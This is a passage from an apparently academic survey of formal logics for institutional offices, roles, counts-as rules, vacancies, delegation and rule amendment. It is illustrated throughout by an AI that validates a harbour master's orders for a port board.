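Even if Ross was right, the terms reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose there are three ways to close a port and ten consequences of closing it. Linking each way directly to each consequence would take thirty rules. Linking each way to the term "closed", and "closed" to each consequence, takes thirteen, and a fourth way of closing the port adds one rule instead of ten. Hindriks quotes a similar remark by the philosopher David Lewis about baseball, that without terms such as "score" each instruction to the players would have to contain the whole rulebook. With the middle term, the AI also has only one fact to look up, and the board can correct that fact in one place.

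J. P. Smit and Filip Buekens, writing at first with the economist Stan du Plessis, make the more radical proposal that incentives can explain institutions without people collectively accepting that anything has a special status. On their view, a border is a line that people have incentives not to cross without permission, and money is something that people have incentives to accept in exchange for goods.

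This may well explain why people follow institutional rules, but it is less helpful in explaining what makes an order valid. Captains might obey Alba's void order because they fear her, or ignore a valid order from Brun because he is new. A defender could reply that courts and the port board also provide incentives, and that these usually favour the valid order. But a court needs some way to decide which order to enforce, and it would be circular for the judge to look only at what the court is likely to do. An AI also needs a way to decide which order to follow. If it treated whoever could most effectively reward and punish people as the harbour master, it would serve anyone who seized control of the port.

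The philosopher Barry Smith raised a problem with the X in Searle's formula: some statuses don't seem to belong to any physical thing. A banknote is a piece of paper that counts as money, but most money is now in bank accounts, and computer records only represent that money. Debts and corporations have no obvious physical X either. Smith called such cases "free-standing Y terms".

Searle accepted the point. In *Making the Social World* he bases his theory on declarations, in which people create a status by representing it as existing. For example, a legislature can declare that anyone who files certain papers thereby creates a corporation. "X counts as Y in context C" becomes one of several ways to create a status. No object has to count as the corporation, but there must be real people who have the rights and duties that come with it.

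Hindriks thinks Searle conceded too easily. A corporation can outlive all its present members, so it can't be identical to them, but they may still constitute it, as a piece of marble constitutes a statue without being identical to it. This reply is harder to apply to a vacant office. If the board dismisses Brun and hasn't yet chosen a successor, no harbour master exists to constitute the office, but the office still has its powers and perhaps an outstanding promise of a berth for June.

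Event rules largely avoid the problem because they need a physical event at the start but no object that remains afterward. The board created the office by passing a resolution, and Alba closed the port by sending an order. For each status in force, the port's AI should be able to identify the act that created it and the rule that gave the act this effect. It doesn't have to find an object that is the office or the closure.

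## How can a logic keep an office apart from the person who holds it?

Brun can use the same telephone to order the port closed and to invite a friend to dinner, but only the order is an act of the harbour master. In the logic of Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, a rule can require that a person hold a certain role, but the rule then applies to every act of the relevant kind that he performs, so a logic for offices also has to represent the capacity in which he acts. English lawyers faced a related problem centuries ago and dealt with it by treating some offices as persons.

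### The office as a person

English lawyers call an office of this kind a corporation sole. It has one member at a time and is supposed to keep its property when the holder changes. Bishops, parish priests, the monarch and many British secretaries of state are corporations sole.

In *The Corporation Sole* (1900), the legal historian Frederic Maitland argues that the corporation sole never kept an office apart from its holder. It grew out of a medieval dispute over who owned the glebe, land that a parish priest, or parson, had the right to use. The parson could not leave it to his heirs. The patron, who chose the parson, had once owned the church but no longer took its profits. The church could not be the owner because, as one lawyer put it in 1421, a parish church was only a house of stones, walls and a roof. Judges were still divided in 1520. Thomas Littleton, who wrote the standard treatise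 on land law, had concluded that full ownership belonged to nobody and existed only "in abeyance", in the contemplation of the law.

Richard Broke's digest of cases, printed in 1568, called the parson a corporation, and the judge Edward Coke later made the corporation sole one of the basic kinds of legal person. An artificial person could have solved the puzzle by owning the glebe between one parson and the next. But Coke still held that the freehold was in abeyance when a parson died. His corporation sole was a mortal man, so it did not exist during the vacancy, when it was needed.

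Maitland's other test is whether the man and the office can deal with each other. Eight men once sold a colliery to a company of which they were the only members, and the Court of Appeal treated this as a sale to a ninth person. But a bishop could not lease land to himself, and Maitland found no case in which a man had sued his own corporation sole. He concluded that the ecclesiastical corporation sole was either just a man or a "juristic abortion". A year later, in *The Crown as Corporation* (1901), he called the corporation sole a "curious freak of English law".

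Both tests are useful for the port. If Brun keeps a boat there, he owes a mooring fee to the office of harbour master, which he holds. An AI that uses a single entry for both Brun and the harbour master would record a debt from Brun to himself, and might reasonably delete it.

Maitland also shows that lawyers could manage succession without an artificial person. In 1468 the chamberlain of London sued on a bond given to an earlier chamberlain "and his successors", and nobody in the argument mentioned a corporation. According to Littleton, a new parson had to honour a charge on the glebe that the old parson had granted with the consent of the patron and the bishop, because the new parson owed his post to those two and should accept what they had lawfully done. The same reasoning could bind Brun to some of Alba's promises, if the board that appointed him had approved them.

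Another example is an executor, who owns some goods in her own right and others in right of the dead person's estate. Lawyers treat her as one person and say in which capacity she holds each thing. José Carmo and Olga Pacheco built a logic that similarly specifies in which capacity a person performs each act.

### Attaching the role to the act

Carmo and Pacheco (2001) give three reasons for recording the capacity in which someone acts. The capacity determines the effects of the act, whether the act is permitted, and what the person has to show to authenticate it. Carmo illustrates the first two with a company administrator who may drive the company's car on duty but perhaps not on holiday. The company probably has to pay for the damage from an accident only if she was on duty.

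One logic separates the two by adding a role to the action operator. E(a:r, s) means that a, acting in role r, brings it about that s. A separate predicate, qual(a:r), means that a holds role r. Brun is harbour master all day, so qual(Brun:harbour master) is still true when he invites a friend at dinner. But E(Brun:harbour master, a friend is invited) should be false, because he isn't acting as harbour master when he invites the friend.

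Some roles are representative, which means that acts in them are acts of an organisation. If o is the port authority, r is the harbour master and s is a closure of up to 72 hours, the rule is:

∀a (E(a:r, s) → E(o:o, s))

In words, if anyone brings about s as harbour master, the port authority thereby brings about s as itself. Carmo also gives a version with the counts-as conditional in place of the arrow. The rule names nobody, so it needs no change when the board replaces Alba. It covers only s. If Brun orders a closure of 96 hours, this rule gives his order no effect, and it does not follow in the logic that he has closed the port for 72 hours. The port needs another rule to put the first 72 hours of his order into effect.

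Carmo defines the duties, permissions and prohibitions of a role through its holders:

- Oᵣs means ∀a (qual(a:r) → O E(a:r, s)). Everyone who holds r must bring about s when acting in r.
- Pᵣs means ∀a (qual(a:r) → P E(a:r, s)). Everyone who holds r may do so.
- Fᵣs means ∀a (qual(a:r) → F E(a:r, s)). Everyone who holds r is forbidden to do so.

An organisation's statute distributes its duties among its posts with rules of the form O E(o:o, s) → Oᵣs. Duties can therefore pass from a post to the organisation and from the organisation to a post. If Alba, as harbour master, promises a shipping line a berth in June, her promise is also the port authority's, and the authority acquires a duty to provide the berth. The statute then passes that duty to whoever is harbour master in June. If that is Brun, he has to provide the berth because the port authority owes it, and he need not inherit anything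 from Alba.

In her doctoral thesis, *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes*, Pacheco (2001) modelled this framework on the legal concepts of the artificial person and representation. She proved its axioms sound, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood in the models she defines. She also used the framework to specify four Portuguese organisations, including a company and a university's engineering school.

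Carmo insists that roles are not agents and do not act. When Brun closes the port, the agents who act are Brun and the port authority, and "harbour master" only describes the capacity in which Brun acts. A role is also distinct from its holders, since one woman can be president of two organisations and a role usually outlasts the people who hold it. It isn't a set of duties either, because the duties can change while the role stays the same.

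This rests on Carmo's view that every duty must come down to what particular agents have to do, because otherwise nobody is answerable if it goes unperformed. He considers a football team with a duty to score five goals. Requiring five goals from each player would be absurd, and a duty on "some player" would leave nobody in particular to blame. He suggests that each player must do his part in the team's scoring five, or at least try to.

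In Carmo's logic, an organisation can have just one person connected with it, so the logic can represent a corporation sole, and it does so better than Coke did. The office is an organisation o with a single post r, held by a person a. Because the person and the office have separate symbols, a bishop can grant himself a lease by acting once in his post and once as himself, and Brun can owe the harbour master's office a mooring fee.

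### When is an act done in a role?

The port's AI receives only a message from Brun, and from that it has to infer E(Brun:harbour master, s), that Brun brought about s as harbour master. Carmo writes D(a, s) to mean that a directly brings about s, with no role attached, and asks when such an act counts as an act in a role. He offers several rules that institutions might adopt.

| Rule | When a direct act counts as done in the role | Example |
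| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of act | The person holds the role, and the act is of a kind that belongs to it. | A notary signs legal documents. |
| Place | The person holds the role and acts on the organisation's premises. | A president acts inside the head office. |
| Credential | The person has shown a document that proves the role. | An owner shows the deeds before selling a building. |
| Any role held | The person holds the role. | A harbour master buys a car. |
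| Permitted acts | The person holds the role, and the role's holders are permitted to do the act. | A harbour master closes the port after consulting the pilots. |

The first rule works well for acts that nobody performs privately, such as closing a port, but it works badly when the notary sells his own house, because he signs that contract as the seller.

A rule that decided whether an act was official by where it was done would count Brun's lunch order as official if he placed it from his desk, but not a closure he radioed in from a boat. Software designers who treat every message from an official account as official are using a version of this rule and can expect the same errors.

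The credential rule needs the dynamic operator, because the person shows the document before she acts. Carmo writes it roughly like this, where R means "the legal system recognises that":

D(a, deeds shown) → [D(a, s)] R E(a:owner, s)

If agent a shows the deeds, then any relevant act of hers at that moment is recognised as an act of the owner. Under a companion formula, no act is recognised this way unless she has shown them. Together the formulas work much like a login and share two of its weaknesses. First, they check the document but not the role, so Alba's old badge would still work after her dismissal unless the designers added qual(a:r) as a condition. Second, a credential proves who Brun is but not in what capacity he is speaking, so once he has logged in, his request to let his brother's yacht jump the queue counts as an order of the harbour master. A seal on each order would be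 better than a login that covers a whole conversation.

#### Any role the person holds

The fourth rule drops every condition except holding the role:

D(a, s) ∧ qual(a:r) ⇒ E(a:r, s)

Carmo compares this rule to a calculus for access control in computer networks. Applied to an office, the rule makes private acts official. Suppose that Brun is the harbour master, who represents the port authority in buying vehicles, and that he buys a family car at the weekend. Because he holds the role, the rule implies that he bought the car as harbour master. By the rule for representative roles, the port authority has therefore bought it.

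This rule can also turn private acts into breaches of official duty. If harbour masters must not take sides in local elections when acting as harbour master, Brun commits a breach by putting a campaign poster in his kitchen window. Anything he asks of the port's AI, about the yacht or anything else, also counts as a request from the harbour master. An AI using this rule would be loyal to one person for as long as his appointment lasted, which is mainly what a role principal is supposed to prevent.

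#### Only permitted acts

The fifth rule adds a condition that looks like a sensible safeguard:

D(a, s) ∧ qual(a:r) ∧ Pᵣs ⇒ E(a:r, s)

If harbour masters may not favour their relatives, Brun's request about the yacht is no longer official. But Alba's closure of the port on Monday was valid, although she had not consulted the pilots. If the AI describes her act in full, as closing the port without consultation, the act is not permitted, so she did not perform it as harbour master and the port stays open. Validity is then no different from permission, as in Lindahl's definition of power. The AI could instead describe her act only as closing the port, which harbour masters may do if they consult first. The closure would then count, but only because the description left out the breach.

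The rule has a worse effect if it is the only way for an act to become official. No officeholder could then do anything forbidden while acting in the role, because the prohibition would make the act private. The board could never find that Alba had failed in her duties as harbour master. In Carmo's example of the company car, a driver who caused an accident by speeding on duty would not count as driving for the company, so the company would owe the victim nothing.

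A recognition rule should therefore not depend on whether the act is permitted. A better rule for the port would require the right kind of act, in an official form, by someone who holds the role at the time. If Brun fills in a priority order for his brother's yacht, he acts as harbour master, even though he may well be abusing his position. The AI can treat the order as official and still report it to the board. If he only mentions the yacht in conversation, he has made a request. Carmo observes that people generally have to give some conventional signal that they are acting in a role. When the signal is missing or unclear, the AI can invite Brun to supply it by asking whether he is giving an order.

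### The vacant office

If the board dismisses Brun on a Friday and appoints nobody until Monday, qual(a:harbour master) is false for every a on Saturday. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false. Oᵣs, Pᵣs and Fᵣs all begin with the condition that a holds r, so all three are true for every s. The harbour master therefore has a duty to close the port and a duty to open it, and is both permitted and forbidden to do either.

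The logic contains no contradiction, because all of these statements are about the holders of the office and it has none. An AI that asked only what particular people must do would notice nothing wrong. But if it listed the harbour master's duties for the weekend, the list would include everything the language can express.

A related problem arises when someone holds the office. Suppose a careless drafter writes one rule that requires the harbour master to do something and another that forbids it. If O obeys axiom D, no person can be under both rules, so Oᵣs and Fᵣs can both be true only if nobody holds the role. The AI could then validly infer from the two inconsistent rules that Brun is not the harbour master.

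A vacancy also violates Carmo's own requirement that a group arrange its affairs so that, whenever it has a duty, some actual person has one. On Saturday the rule that passes the port's duties to the harbour master is still true, so a check that every duty belongs to some post would succeed, even though nobody has to do anything. Carmo also describes a possible policy under which an organisation always acts through its president. A port authority with the same policy about its harbour master could not lift a closure until Monday.

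One repair is to add to each definition the condition that somebody holds the role. Every statement of the office's duties, permissions and prohibitions is then false on Saturday, which removes the absurd list but also the sensible duties. "The harbour master must consult the pilots before closing the port" would be false all weekend, although nobody had amended the rules.

A better repair for standing rules puts a necessity operator in front:

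□∀a (qual(a:r) → O E(a:r, s))

Here □ means "in every situation where the port's rules are as they are now, whoever holds its offices". Some of these situations include a harbour master who has no duty to dance on the pier, so the office no longer has that duty. The duty to consult remains, because it applies to the harbour master in all of them. Jones and Sergot's operator for what an institution recognises can't replace □, because an institution that recognises that the post is vacant also recognises, by axiom K, every conditional about its holders. □ has to keep the rules fixed and let who is in office vary.

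The rules alone don't settle particular promises, since the berth in June also depends on what Alba did. The simplest solution is to keep the duty with the port authority, O E(o:o, s), and have it also bind the harbour master whenever there is one. The shipping line then has a claim against the port authority on Saturday. An office that belongs to no organisation, like the medieval parson's, would first have to become an organisation with one post.

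None of these repairs gives anyone the power to act over the weekend, so the rules have to name a deputy. According to Maitland, English law tended to rely on living people rather than fictions in such cases. When someone died without a will, the bishop took charge of the goods, and later the judge of the probate court did. In his second article, Maitland recalls an earlier period when the king's peace died with the king and, in the jurist Frederick Pollock's words, "every man that could forthwith robbed another".

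### From one holder to the next

When Brun replaces Alba, qual(Alba:harbour master) becomes false and qual(Brun:harbour master) becomes true. The role's duties then apply to Brun without any change to the rules. But the logic can describe only one situation at a time. Carmo admits that it provides no way to reason about time or the effects of changes, and calls this a severe limitation.

Alba's closure shows why. On Wednesday the port is closed because she closed it as harbour master, so the AI should accept E(Alba:harbour master, the port is closed). A natural principle is that only someone who holds a role can act in it, E(a:r, s) → qual(a:r). Together these imply that Alba is still harbour master on Wednesday. An AI that knows she isn't would have to give up the principle or deny that she closed the port as harbour master.

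The principle should compare the act with the person's role at the time of the act, but the logic cannot express this. Where an act changes a person's qualifications, Carmo says the relevant moment seems to be immediately before the act. Suppose Brun resigns as harbour master by sending the board a letter, which ends his tenure. If we judged his role by the situation just after he sent it, he would count as a private person and could not have resigned as harbour master.

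He proposes combining the action operators with dynamic logic, as in the rule about the deeds, but only sketches the combination. For the port, the simplest version would record the time of every act and of each person's time in office. Alba held the role at noon on Monday and ordered the closure then, and no later entry changes either fact. The AI would still need a rule that closures stay in force after the person who ordered them has left.

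### Roles as described agents

Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre, who work on systems of software agents, reject the sharp line between roles and agents. In *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, they start from the way people explain each other's behaviour, by attributing beliefs and goals. They argue that people understand institutions the same way. An institution's goals correspond to its rules about what people must do, and its beliefs to its counts-as rules. The institution in turn attributes beliefs and goals to its roles. A role's beliefs represent its expertise and its goals represent its responsibilities, and whoever plays the role has to act as if these beliefs and goals were their own.

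An office can require its holder to act as though they believe something they don't. An advocate in court, for example, must argue as though she believes her client is innocent, even if she thinks he is guilty. Brun may think the pilots are fools, but as harbour master he has to treat their advice as worth having. Carmo and Pacheco's logic offers little help in separating an office from its holder's beliefs.

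Boella and van der Torre (2007), in *The ontological properties of social roles in multi-agent systems*, attribute three main properties to roles:

- An institution's definition contains the definitions of its roles. The constitution of a presidential state defines the president, and without a president it would be a different state.
- Roles carry powers. A director can commit her department to pay for goods by signing an order, take on new responsibilities for her own role, and give commands to employees.
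- Roles can play other roles. An employee, for instance, can be a project leader.

The third property is useful when one post comes with another. Suppose the harbour master, whoever that is, chairs the port's safety committee. In this model the role of harbour master plays the role of chairman, so the chair passes to Brun when he replaces Alba, without a separate appointment. Carmo could get the same result with a rule that whoever is qualified as harbour master is qualified as chairman.

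Boella and van der Torre also say that only real agents, human or artificial, act in the world, so the two sides disagree less about action than their slogans suggest. Their roles are descriptions that real agents carry out. The more important difference is that their roles have their own state. In the paper's main example, an action by an agent playing a role in an organisation produces an institutional fact, which adds a goal to the role. Alba's promise could add the goal of providing a berth in June. According to Boella and van der Torre, a new player takes on the role's current goals, so the berth becomes Brun's responsibility. But the update in their model only adds goals and beliefs, so the goal would remain after the ship had left.

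Boella and van der Torre's formal model does not quite capture the succession they describe. A function, PL, assigns a player to every role, but the rule that gives the agent's action its effect mentions only the action, not PL. If someone changes the player from Alba to Brun, Alba's action keeps its effect until the designers rewrite the rule or reassign the action to Brun. Similarly, the definition of a role's powers refers to the role's own actions, although the model gives roles none. They presumably mean the actions of whoever plays the role, and writing the rules that way would solve both problems.

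Even then, the model would not mark the capacity in which the player acts. If an action by the player creates a commitment, it does so whenever the player performs it, including at home. The model's structure thus builds in Carmo's rule that any role will do. PL also has to assign a player to every role, so the model cannot represent a vacancy unless the designers allow PL to be undefined for some roles.

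In *A Foundational Ontology of Organizations and Roles*, Boella and van der Torre avoid the last difficulty. They build on earlier work by Masolo and colleagues, in which CF(x, y, t) means that x falls under the concept y at time t. Alba can fall under "harbour master" on Monday and Brun on Wednesday. If nobody does on Saturday, the concept still exists because the port's rules still define it. If the port authority ceases to exist, its offices disappear too.

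One definition requires roles to be "anti-rigid", which means that anyone who has a role at one time exists at some other time without it. Harbour masters meet this condition, but an infant who was born king and died on the throne would not. Under the definition as written, one such reign would mean that "king" is not a role. It would be safer to require only that a holder could exist without the role.

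The ontology treats powers as a kind of access. Each part of an organisation has private properties that outsiders cannot change but other parts of the same organisation can reach. Boella and van der Torre consider this safe because a single author defines all the parts together. But in the port, the harbour master and the board both belong to the port authority, so the definition allows an act of Brun's to reach the board's power to dismiss him. Boella and van der Torre note that access is only an outer limit, that each act's definition determines what the act changes, and that designers can adopt a stricter version. An office with a fixed place under a board needs the stricter version, because the board's immunity stops Brun from making his own appointment permanent.

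The model doesn't authorize an AI to close the port whenever that would serve the role's goal of keeping ships safe, because the institution assigns the role's goals to guide its player. Describing an office as an agent with goals could also obscure this limit. The AI can reasonably use the goals to interpret an ambiguous order from Brun, but it still needs an order before closing the port.

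## How are exceptions and changes to an office's own rules represented?

In the port next to Alba's, a closure without consultation is void. Suppose its board lets the harbour master close the port without consulting the pilots in an emergency, such as a tanker leaking oil. In Jones and Sergot's logic, the drafters would have to fit both the consultation requirement and the emergency exception into the condition of one counts-as rule, and rewrite that rule whenever the board added another exception. Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute introduced in the 1980s, lets them write each exception as a separate rule and rank the rules.

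### Rules that can lose

A theory in defeasible logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking. There are three types of rule:

- A strict rule, A → B, has no exceptions. For example, anyone who chairs the board is a member of it.
- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, establishes B when A holds, unless something defeats it.
- A defeater, A ⤳ ¬B, can stop other rules from establishing B, but it cannot establish ¬B.

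The ranking matters only between rules with conflicting conclusions, and r > t means that r prevails over t. The neighbouring port needs three defeasible rules:

- r1: order ⇒ closed
- r2: order, no consultation ⇒ ¬closed
- r3: order, no consultation, leak ⇒ closed

The ranking is r2 > r1 and r3 > r2.

Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, set out the test for a defeasible conclusion. At least one rule in its favour must have conditions that all hold. Every rule against it must either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule in its favour that applies. (Strict rules and facts override all of this.)

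Suppose the harbour master orders a closure without consulting anyone, and no tanker is leaking. Rule r2 then supports "not closed". Rules r1 and r3 support "closed", but r1 ranks below r2 and r3's condition fails, so the port is open. If a tanker is leaking, r3 applies and outranks r2, so the port is closed. The extra fact has overturned a conclusion, which cannot happen in standard logic. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) notes that drafters can keep adding exceptions to exceptions in this way.

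A defeater would suit a security alert. If someone has stolen the harbour master's password, the AI has a reason to doubt an order to close the port, but no evidence that the port is open. A defeater blocks r1 without supporting the opposite conclusion, so the AI can prove neither "closed" nor "not closed". The AI's designers must decide separately what it should do with the ships in that case.

Rule r2 applies only if the AI can prove that the harbour master did not consult. If the pilots' log is blank because nobody has filled it in, the AI may be unable to prove this, and the closure stands. Designers who want the opposite result can add a rule with no conditions, "⇒ no consultation", and a stronger rule under which a log entry establishes consultation. A blank log then makes the closure void. This choice effectively assigns the burden of proof, and designers have to make it for every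 condition on an office's power.

### Official acts as defeasible rules

Governatori and Rotolo extend the logic with two families of rules. Counts-as rules, written ⇒c, give an act or fact its institutional meaning. Results-in rules, written ⇒i, give the results of what agent i does. In their auction, the two work together:

- i raises a hand, the auction has begun ⇒c i bids
- i bids, the auction has begun ⇒i there is an offer

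If i raises a hand, the rules yield E(i, there is an offer), which means that i has made an offer. The framework has no separate symbol for institutional power. A person has a power when the rules give her act an institutional result, so the power can have exceptions because the rules can. For instance, raising a hand might not count as an offer if the person is also scratching her head.

Exceptions limit how counts-as rules can combine. Raising a hand might count as bidding, but raising a hand and scratching one's head might not. A man who does both has still raised a hand, so if counts-as rules always formed chains, he would have bid. Governatori and Rotolo therefore do not allow unrestricted chaining.

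They also represent attempts. An agent attempts a result if some chain of rules leads from the agent's acts to the result when we ignore everything that opposes it. The head-scratcher has attempted to make an offer, although he has not made one.

Whether Alba's message on Tuesday evening counts as an attempt to reopen the port depends on how the drafters wrote the rule. If they made being harbour master a condition of reopening the port, her message has no effect and the logic does not classify it as an attempt. They could instead write that anyone's message reopens the port, with a stronger exception for people who are not harbour master. Her message still has no effect, but it counts as an attempt, which the board might want to know about. This second version is dangerous because, if the register of appointments is unavailable, the AI may be unable to prove that a stranger is not the harbour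 master, and the stranger's message would then reopen the port. It is safer to make the office a condition and log failed orders separately.

The framework also covers delegation. In one example, a company's finance department lets the shipping department prepare invoices for normal orders. When a shipping clerk signs an invoice, the rules imply that the shipping department has prepared it, and therefore that the finance department has prepared it through its delegate, so the goods can leave. A stronger rule makes an exception for special orders, which someone in the finance department has to sign.

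Governatori and Rotolo's version of this exception applies only if the shipping department has made the invoice ready, but it concludes that the invoice is not ready. If a shipping clerk signs a special invoice anyway, the exception depends on the conclusion it blocks. Their proof conditions then don't determine whether the invoice is ready. The goods correctly stay in the warehouse, but an AI could not cite the exception as the reason. Making the exception depend on the clerk's signature instead would solve the problem.

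This treatment of delegation comes from a 2004 article by Governatori, Rotolo, Gelati and Sartor. The article analysed declarative power, the ability to create duties and powers for other people simply by proclaiming them, and mandate, under which a representative has a duty to act as the principal has asked.

The 2008 framework's main attraction is its speed. The time needed to draw every conclusion from a theory is proportional to the number of rules times the number of basic facts and actions times the number of agents. With 200 rules, 500 facts and actions and ten agents, that is about a million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Rong and Ding's logic, by contrast, has a doubly exponential bound. Governatori and Rotolo make their framework fast by keeping its language simple. Each rule has a list of basic conditions and one basic conclusion, so the conclusion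 cannot be that either the harbour master or her deputy has closed the port.

The framework has no operators for obligation or permission and doesn't represent time. Later versions of defeasible logic added obligations and remained fast. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses one of these versions, with the theorem prover SPINdle, to guide a learning agent.

### Powers over powers

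Brun could try to change the 72-hour limit instead of looking for an exception to it. *Governing Governance* (King 2016) represents the power to change rules with counts-as rules whose result is a change in the rules. For example, a government's vote counts as enacting a law.

Suppose Brun announces that the harbour master can now close the port for 96 hours. In Hohfeld's terms, he has a disability, because he has no power to change the limit, just as he has none over his own dismissal. Everyone whose position would have changed holds the matching immunity, including captains, who would face longer closures. The AI can establish this by looking for a rule that makes the harbour master's announcement count as a change in the limit. It finds such a rule only for the board's resolutions, so the limit remains 72 hours.

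At this check, the existing rules have to block any attempt to enlarge the office, because every other check applies whatever rules are in force. If Brun's announcement took effect, his next four-day closure would pass the other checks, since it would come from the right person, in the right form and within the new limit.

The same check must therefore cover anything that has the effect of an amendment. If Brun could reverse the ranking of two rules, he could turn an exception on or off without changing its wording. A ruling that "hour" means "working hour" would extend 72 hours to nine eight-hour days. Brun could also keep the limit and change what counts as a resolution of the board.

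A limit on amendment can also be left open to amendment itself. Suppose the board lets Brun, the harbour master, amend any of the port's rules except those on dismissal. He could first delete the exception and then amend the rules on dismissal, and both steps would apparently be within his powers. *A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva 2004) discusses the Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho, who defends this two-step route for his country's constitution. The constitution forbids amendments aimed at abolishing the federal state, free elections, the separation of powers or individual rights, but it does not list the clause containing these prohibitions among the things protected.

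Da Silva rejects the argument. The power to amend comes from a higher authority, and in his view nobody can change the limits of a power that somebody else has granted. Otherwise a president could extend their own powers whenever the constitution didn't forbid it. He also adopts the legal theorist Moreso's principle that the holder of such a power cannot pass it to someone else or replace the procedure for using it. Some German states expressly protect the limiting clause, which Da Silva considers redundant. In software this protection takes almost no effort to add, and designers should include the limiting clause in its own list of protected rules instead of trusting the AI to infer that it is protected.

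### Replaying history under new rules

*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) gives the most detailed formal account of rule changes. Every rule has an identifier, and the institution's state includes which rules are active. An event can activate or deactivate a rule from a date in the past, present or future, but only if an active counts-as rule gives the event that effect.

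Each successful change produces a new version of the institution. The framework then replays all events from the beginning, with the changed rule in force from the chosen date. It therefore has two timelines, one for events within a version and one for the sequence of versions. Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory in Defeasible Logic*, explains that earlier work on defeasible logic had suggested using two timelines because standard methods for revising a set of beliefs did not suit retroactive changes.

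Suppose that a week after Brun orders his four-day closure, the board raises the limit to 96 hours. If the new limit applies only from the date of the resolution, the replay changes nothing. If the board backdates the new limit to the previous month, his order closed the port for all 96 hours, and a captain who sailed in during the eightieth hour now counts as having broken a duty he did not have at the time.

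The framework can prevent this by making a change depend on its own effects. King and colleagues use such a condition to represent the ban on retroactive criminal laws in the European Convention on Human Rights. A change takes effect only if it would not add a duty to anyone's past. With the same condition, the port would reject the backdated limit.

In the example of a tax on business partners, the government votes to delete one tax rule and bring back an older, harsher one, backdated. Under the condition, the deletion succeeds because it creates no new duties in the past, but the return of the older rule fails, which leaves the country with neither rule. A port board that deleted "72 hours" and inserted "96 hours" as two separate changes would run the same risk, so a replacement should succeed or fail as a whole.

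Some changes affect the rules that authorise them. For example, Ada and Bertrand can change the law together as long as neither is a criminal. They pass a law that makes anyone found guilty a criminal, a court finds Bertrand guilty, and their next vote has no effect. This is logically consistent, since each vote depends only on the situation at the time. Retroactive changes are harder. Suppose a parliament votes to remove, from a date before the vote, the rule that lets it remove rules. If the vote succeeded, the parliament would already have lacked the power to pass it.

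King and colleagues deal with this by looking for a self-consistent history, in which every successful change is allowed by the resulting rules. The parliament's vote does not succeed in any such history, so it fails. Sometimes several histories are consistent, including one in which an otherwise valid vote has no effect. They then favor histories in which changes succeed, giving priority to the earliest changes.

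One retroactive change can also undo another. Suppose a parliament requires people to paint new fences white, and somebody builds a fence. The monarch then cancels the rule retroactively by decree, but the parliament retroactively removes the monarch's power to cancel rules. In the new version of the rules, the decree has no effect, so the owner has to paint the fence after all. Removing an office's power from a past date can change the outcome of many settled matters, and an AI should list the affected matters for the board before it applies the change.

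Lawyers distinguish abrogation, which removes a rule but can leave its past effects in place, from annulment, which removes the effects too. Governatori and Rotolo model both in *Changing Legal Systems* by adding time to defeasible logic. In the port, abrogating the harbour master's power to waive mooring fees would leave existing waivers in place, while annulling it would cancel them, and the shipping lines would owe the fees.

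King and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express a blanket ban on retroactive changes, such as the one in the US Constitution. Drafters can only leave out rules that permit such changes, and they would have to make sure that no later rule permitted one by accident.

### Ross's puzzle

The port board can amend the harbour master's rules, but somebody must also be able to amend the board's. Alf Ross, who invented the tû-tû tribe, argued in 1969 that a clause on amendment cannot authorise its own replacement. Applied to a charter for the port, his argument runs as follows:

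1. The charter can be amended by a two-thirds vote of the board, and in no other way.
2. By a two-thirds vote, the board adopts a new clause: the charter can be amended by a simple majority, and in no other way.
3. Therefore, the charter can be amended by a simple majority, and in no other way.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise. This cannot happen in a valid argument with consistent premises, so Ross thought the new clause could not get its validity from the old one. He also argued that a clause that refers to itself is meaningless. Hart replied that "nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" has a clear meaning because it refers to other things as well as to itself. Suber notes in *Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that Ross weakened his claim in response.

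To explain how such clauses can be replaced, Ross proposed a more basic rule that never changes. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the original clause set up until it names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Parents might similarly tell their children to obey a babysitter and anyone she appoints in her place. The philosopher Norbert Hoerster objected that after a hundred successive clauses, people would care only which one the community accepts now, not what the first one was.

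The most natural reply to Ross is that the two clauses are never in force together. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law* (Ratti 2019) reports that the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin held that they belong to two successive constitutions and therefore don't conflict. Ratti objects that this assumes the new clause has replaced the old one, which requires either an express repeal or a rule that later law prevails. Suber adds that Ross could still object that if legal validity passes from one clause to the next by logical inference, the inference is invalid even if the clauses are in force at different times.

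The framework of King and colleagues avoids this difficulty by treating a vote as an event rather than a step in an argument. The vote deactivates one rule and activates another, and it can undermine itself only if it is backdated. Software for an office can use this solution without much philosophical analysis.

Designers still have to decide how far the board's power over itself should extend. Suber uses Hart's distinction between "self-embracing" power, which its holder can use to limit that power permanently, and "continuing" power, which its holder cannot limit in this way. If the board's power is self-embracing, the board could vote to give Brun his post for life, and no later board could dismiss him. The board's immunity against Brun doesn't protect it from its own vote. Continuing power would protect it, and is therefore the better choice for an office that an AI serves.

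At the top of a legal system, no higher body can change the amending clause, so it remains unclear whether a change to it is valid. Da Silva thinks that anyone who changes such a clause breaks the chain of legal authority and starts a new constitution, even if the change is peaceful. Suber points out that 47 American states had amended their amending clauses when he wrote, and that no court had struck down any of the changes. He concludes that law is whatever people accept as law, even if it contains a contradiction.

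In 1985, an amendment to Brazil's authoritarian constitution of 1969 called the assembly that wrote the country's present constitution. Da Silva argues that the amendment was invalid under the constitution it amended, because a power to amend a constitution does not include the power to abolish it. On his analysis, an AI that insisted on an unbroken chain of valid changes would have stayed loyal to the authoritarian constitution. If it had instead followed whatever rules officials accepted, it would have moved to the new constitution, but it would also have gone along with a successful coup.

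## How do software institutions run roles, powers and violations?

The port's AI needs a program that determines which official act, if any, a message amounts to and updates the record of what is in force. Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which many independently written programs interact, have built several such programs, mostly for markets. They disagree about what the software should do when a participant tries something the rules forbid.

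### Electronic institutions

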